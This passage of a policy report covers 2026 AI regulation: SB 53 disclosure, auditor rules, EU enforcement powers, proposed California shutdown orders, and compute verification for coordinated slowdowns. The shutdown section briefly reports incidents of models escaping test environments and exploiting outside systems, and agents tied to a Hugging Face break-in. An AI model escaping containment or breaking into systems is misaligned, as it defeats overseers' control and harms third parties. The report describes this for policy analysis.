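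Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that companies overwhelm officials with technical material only the companies can produce, which is one worry about rulemaking. In comments of equal length, trade associations, governments, civil society groups and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, so companies may leave some of the formal argument to the groups that represent them.

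| | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Research citations that were preprints, meaning papers not yet peer-reviewed | 42% |
| Cited preprints that journals or conferences later published after review | 44% |
| Commenters who cited their own organisation's work at least once | 56% |
| Share of all self-citations that came from the top 5% of commenters | 55% |

Businesses were not clearly more likely than others to cite their own research, but when they did, 64% of the cited work was preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities.

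Tran and colleagues say that the scarcity of evidence in business comments conflicts with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. They describe those calls as a potential delay tactic, but the study can't establish motive. "Business" here includes all companies that commented, not just AI developers, and a count of citations does not measure their quality or influence. Companies can also reach officials through lobbying and testimony, which the study did not cover.

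The results suggest a problem for anyone who wants regulators to wait for evidence. Most of the citations come from people outside the companies, but the companies hold the results of internal tests and the records of what models did, so an agency could read every comment and still learn nothing about an unreleased model.

### What the laws oblige anyone to do

Laws like SB 53 are meant to fix that. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, says SB 53 was designed to generate evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes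 faster than detailed rules can. The institute also published Rinehart's essay, so some sceptics of regulation now accept this step.

The table sorts the main laws and public bodies by what they do, and asks whether a worrying finding obliges anyone to act.

| Function | What exists in December 2026 | Does a worrying finding oblige anyone to act? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | California, Illinois and the EU have rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027 | In California, a company must follow its own published safety framework, but it can rewrite it |
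| Incident reporting | The same four have rules | The company must report, but California does not have to respond |
| Audit | California is setting up a system for approving auditors | No, because the state does not require audits |
| Public testing | Britain and the United States have institutes that test models | No |
| Power to restrict | The European Commission has it, and California has proposed it | The Commission may act but does not have to |

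SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will give them 72 hours. In California, a large developer, defined as one with yearly revenue above $500 million, faces a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The law makes company promises enforceable, but the fine is too small to stop a company that expects a new model to earn billions.

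Two California laws set rules for AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the state passed both in September 2026. One requires anyone who sells certain AI audits to register from 2029 and meet standards of independence. For example, a person who had material responsibility for the work under audit in the past 12 months can't take part in the audit. The other creates a voluntary credential for auditors whom the state considers especially qualified. A court may still take an audit into account if someone sues over harm.

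The EU goes furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An expert panel can alert the Commission to a systemic risk, but the Commission decides how to respond. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess such risks themselves and reduce any they find. But these rules apply to models on the EU market and may not cover one that a company uses only for its own research.

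The British and American institutes have no comparable powers. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation, often before release, but it cannot forbid a release. Winter and Bullock report that it has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and that the two sometimes test models together. Public testers like these have less reason than a company to play down a bad result, so their findings are valuable even though nobody has to act on them. But they depend on companies for access, and may hesitate to antagonize them for fear of losing it.

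### Proposals for a power to stop

In November 2026 California's government proposed to close some of these gaps. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state's report followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

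The most direct new power would be an emergency shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the danger passed. These limits address much of Winter and Bullock's concern about emergency powers.

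The power to order a shutdown might still come too late, because it requires compelling evidence of an imminent threat. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until nine days after the break-in began, so the state could not have had such evidence in time. The proposed outside testers would be more useful here than the shutdown order, since they might notice the problem earlier.

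None of this is law yet. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass with a two-thirds vote as urgent measures. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would start in January 2028, more than 13 months after the report. If some measure of capability doubled every four months, it would grow about tenfold in that time. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes a proposed ballot initiative that would go further. It would create a commission that could delay some increases in AI capability, issue emergency orders and fine companies up to 20% of their Californian revenue for certain violations.

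Newsom's change of position is a fair test of gathering evidence before regulating. He rejected mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024 for lack of evidence. Twenty-six months later, his government responded to failures that killed no one by asking for mandatory outside checks and a shutdown power of its own. But that power still does not exist, and the next failure may be worse.

### Slowing down together

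A single state's limits could push development elsewhere, so several proposals depend on cooperation. Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* sets out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. A company can take that step without anyone else's consent, and it would produce evidence immediately. The other two steps are much harder, because each company or country would want to know that its rivals were slowing down too.

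That requires verification, as it did for nuclear tests. Computing power is the most promising thing to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they are working on. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove to inspectors how they had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

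If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's tracked chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run. If it used 0.1% of the chips, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Sampling therefore works well for detecting very large runs, but smaller ones require many more checks, and runs on untracked chips would be missed. As developers learn to train powerful models with less computing power, as DeepSeek did, the limit on computing power would have to fall and inspectors would have to check more chips.

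Governments are far from such an agreement, but the United States and China have begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios. The channel could give each side earlier warning of an accident in the other's laboratories. It sets no limits, and neither country has agreed to inspections.

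The American president also opposes slowing down. The Associated Press reported in late September that Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and he had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. A president who thinks that slowing down would hand the lead to China has little reason to prepare a legal power to slow AI development. An agreement that bound both countries would weaken that objection, though someone would first have to show that compliance could be verified.

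Federal opposition also threatens laws for gathering evidence. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing nearly all AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock accept that federal rules should eventually replace many state ones, but they want Congress to pass the federal rules first. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, California would lose its right to incident reports and its chance to create a shutdown power.
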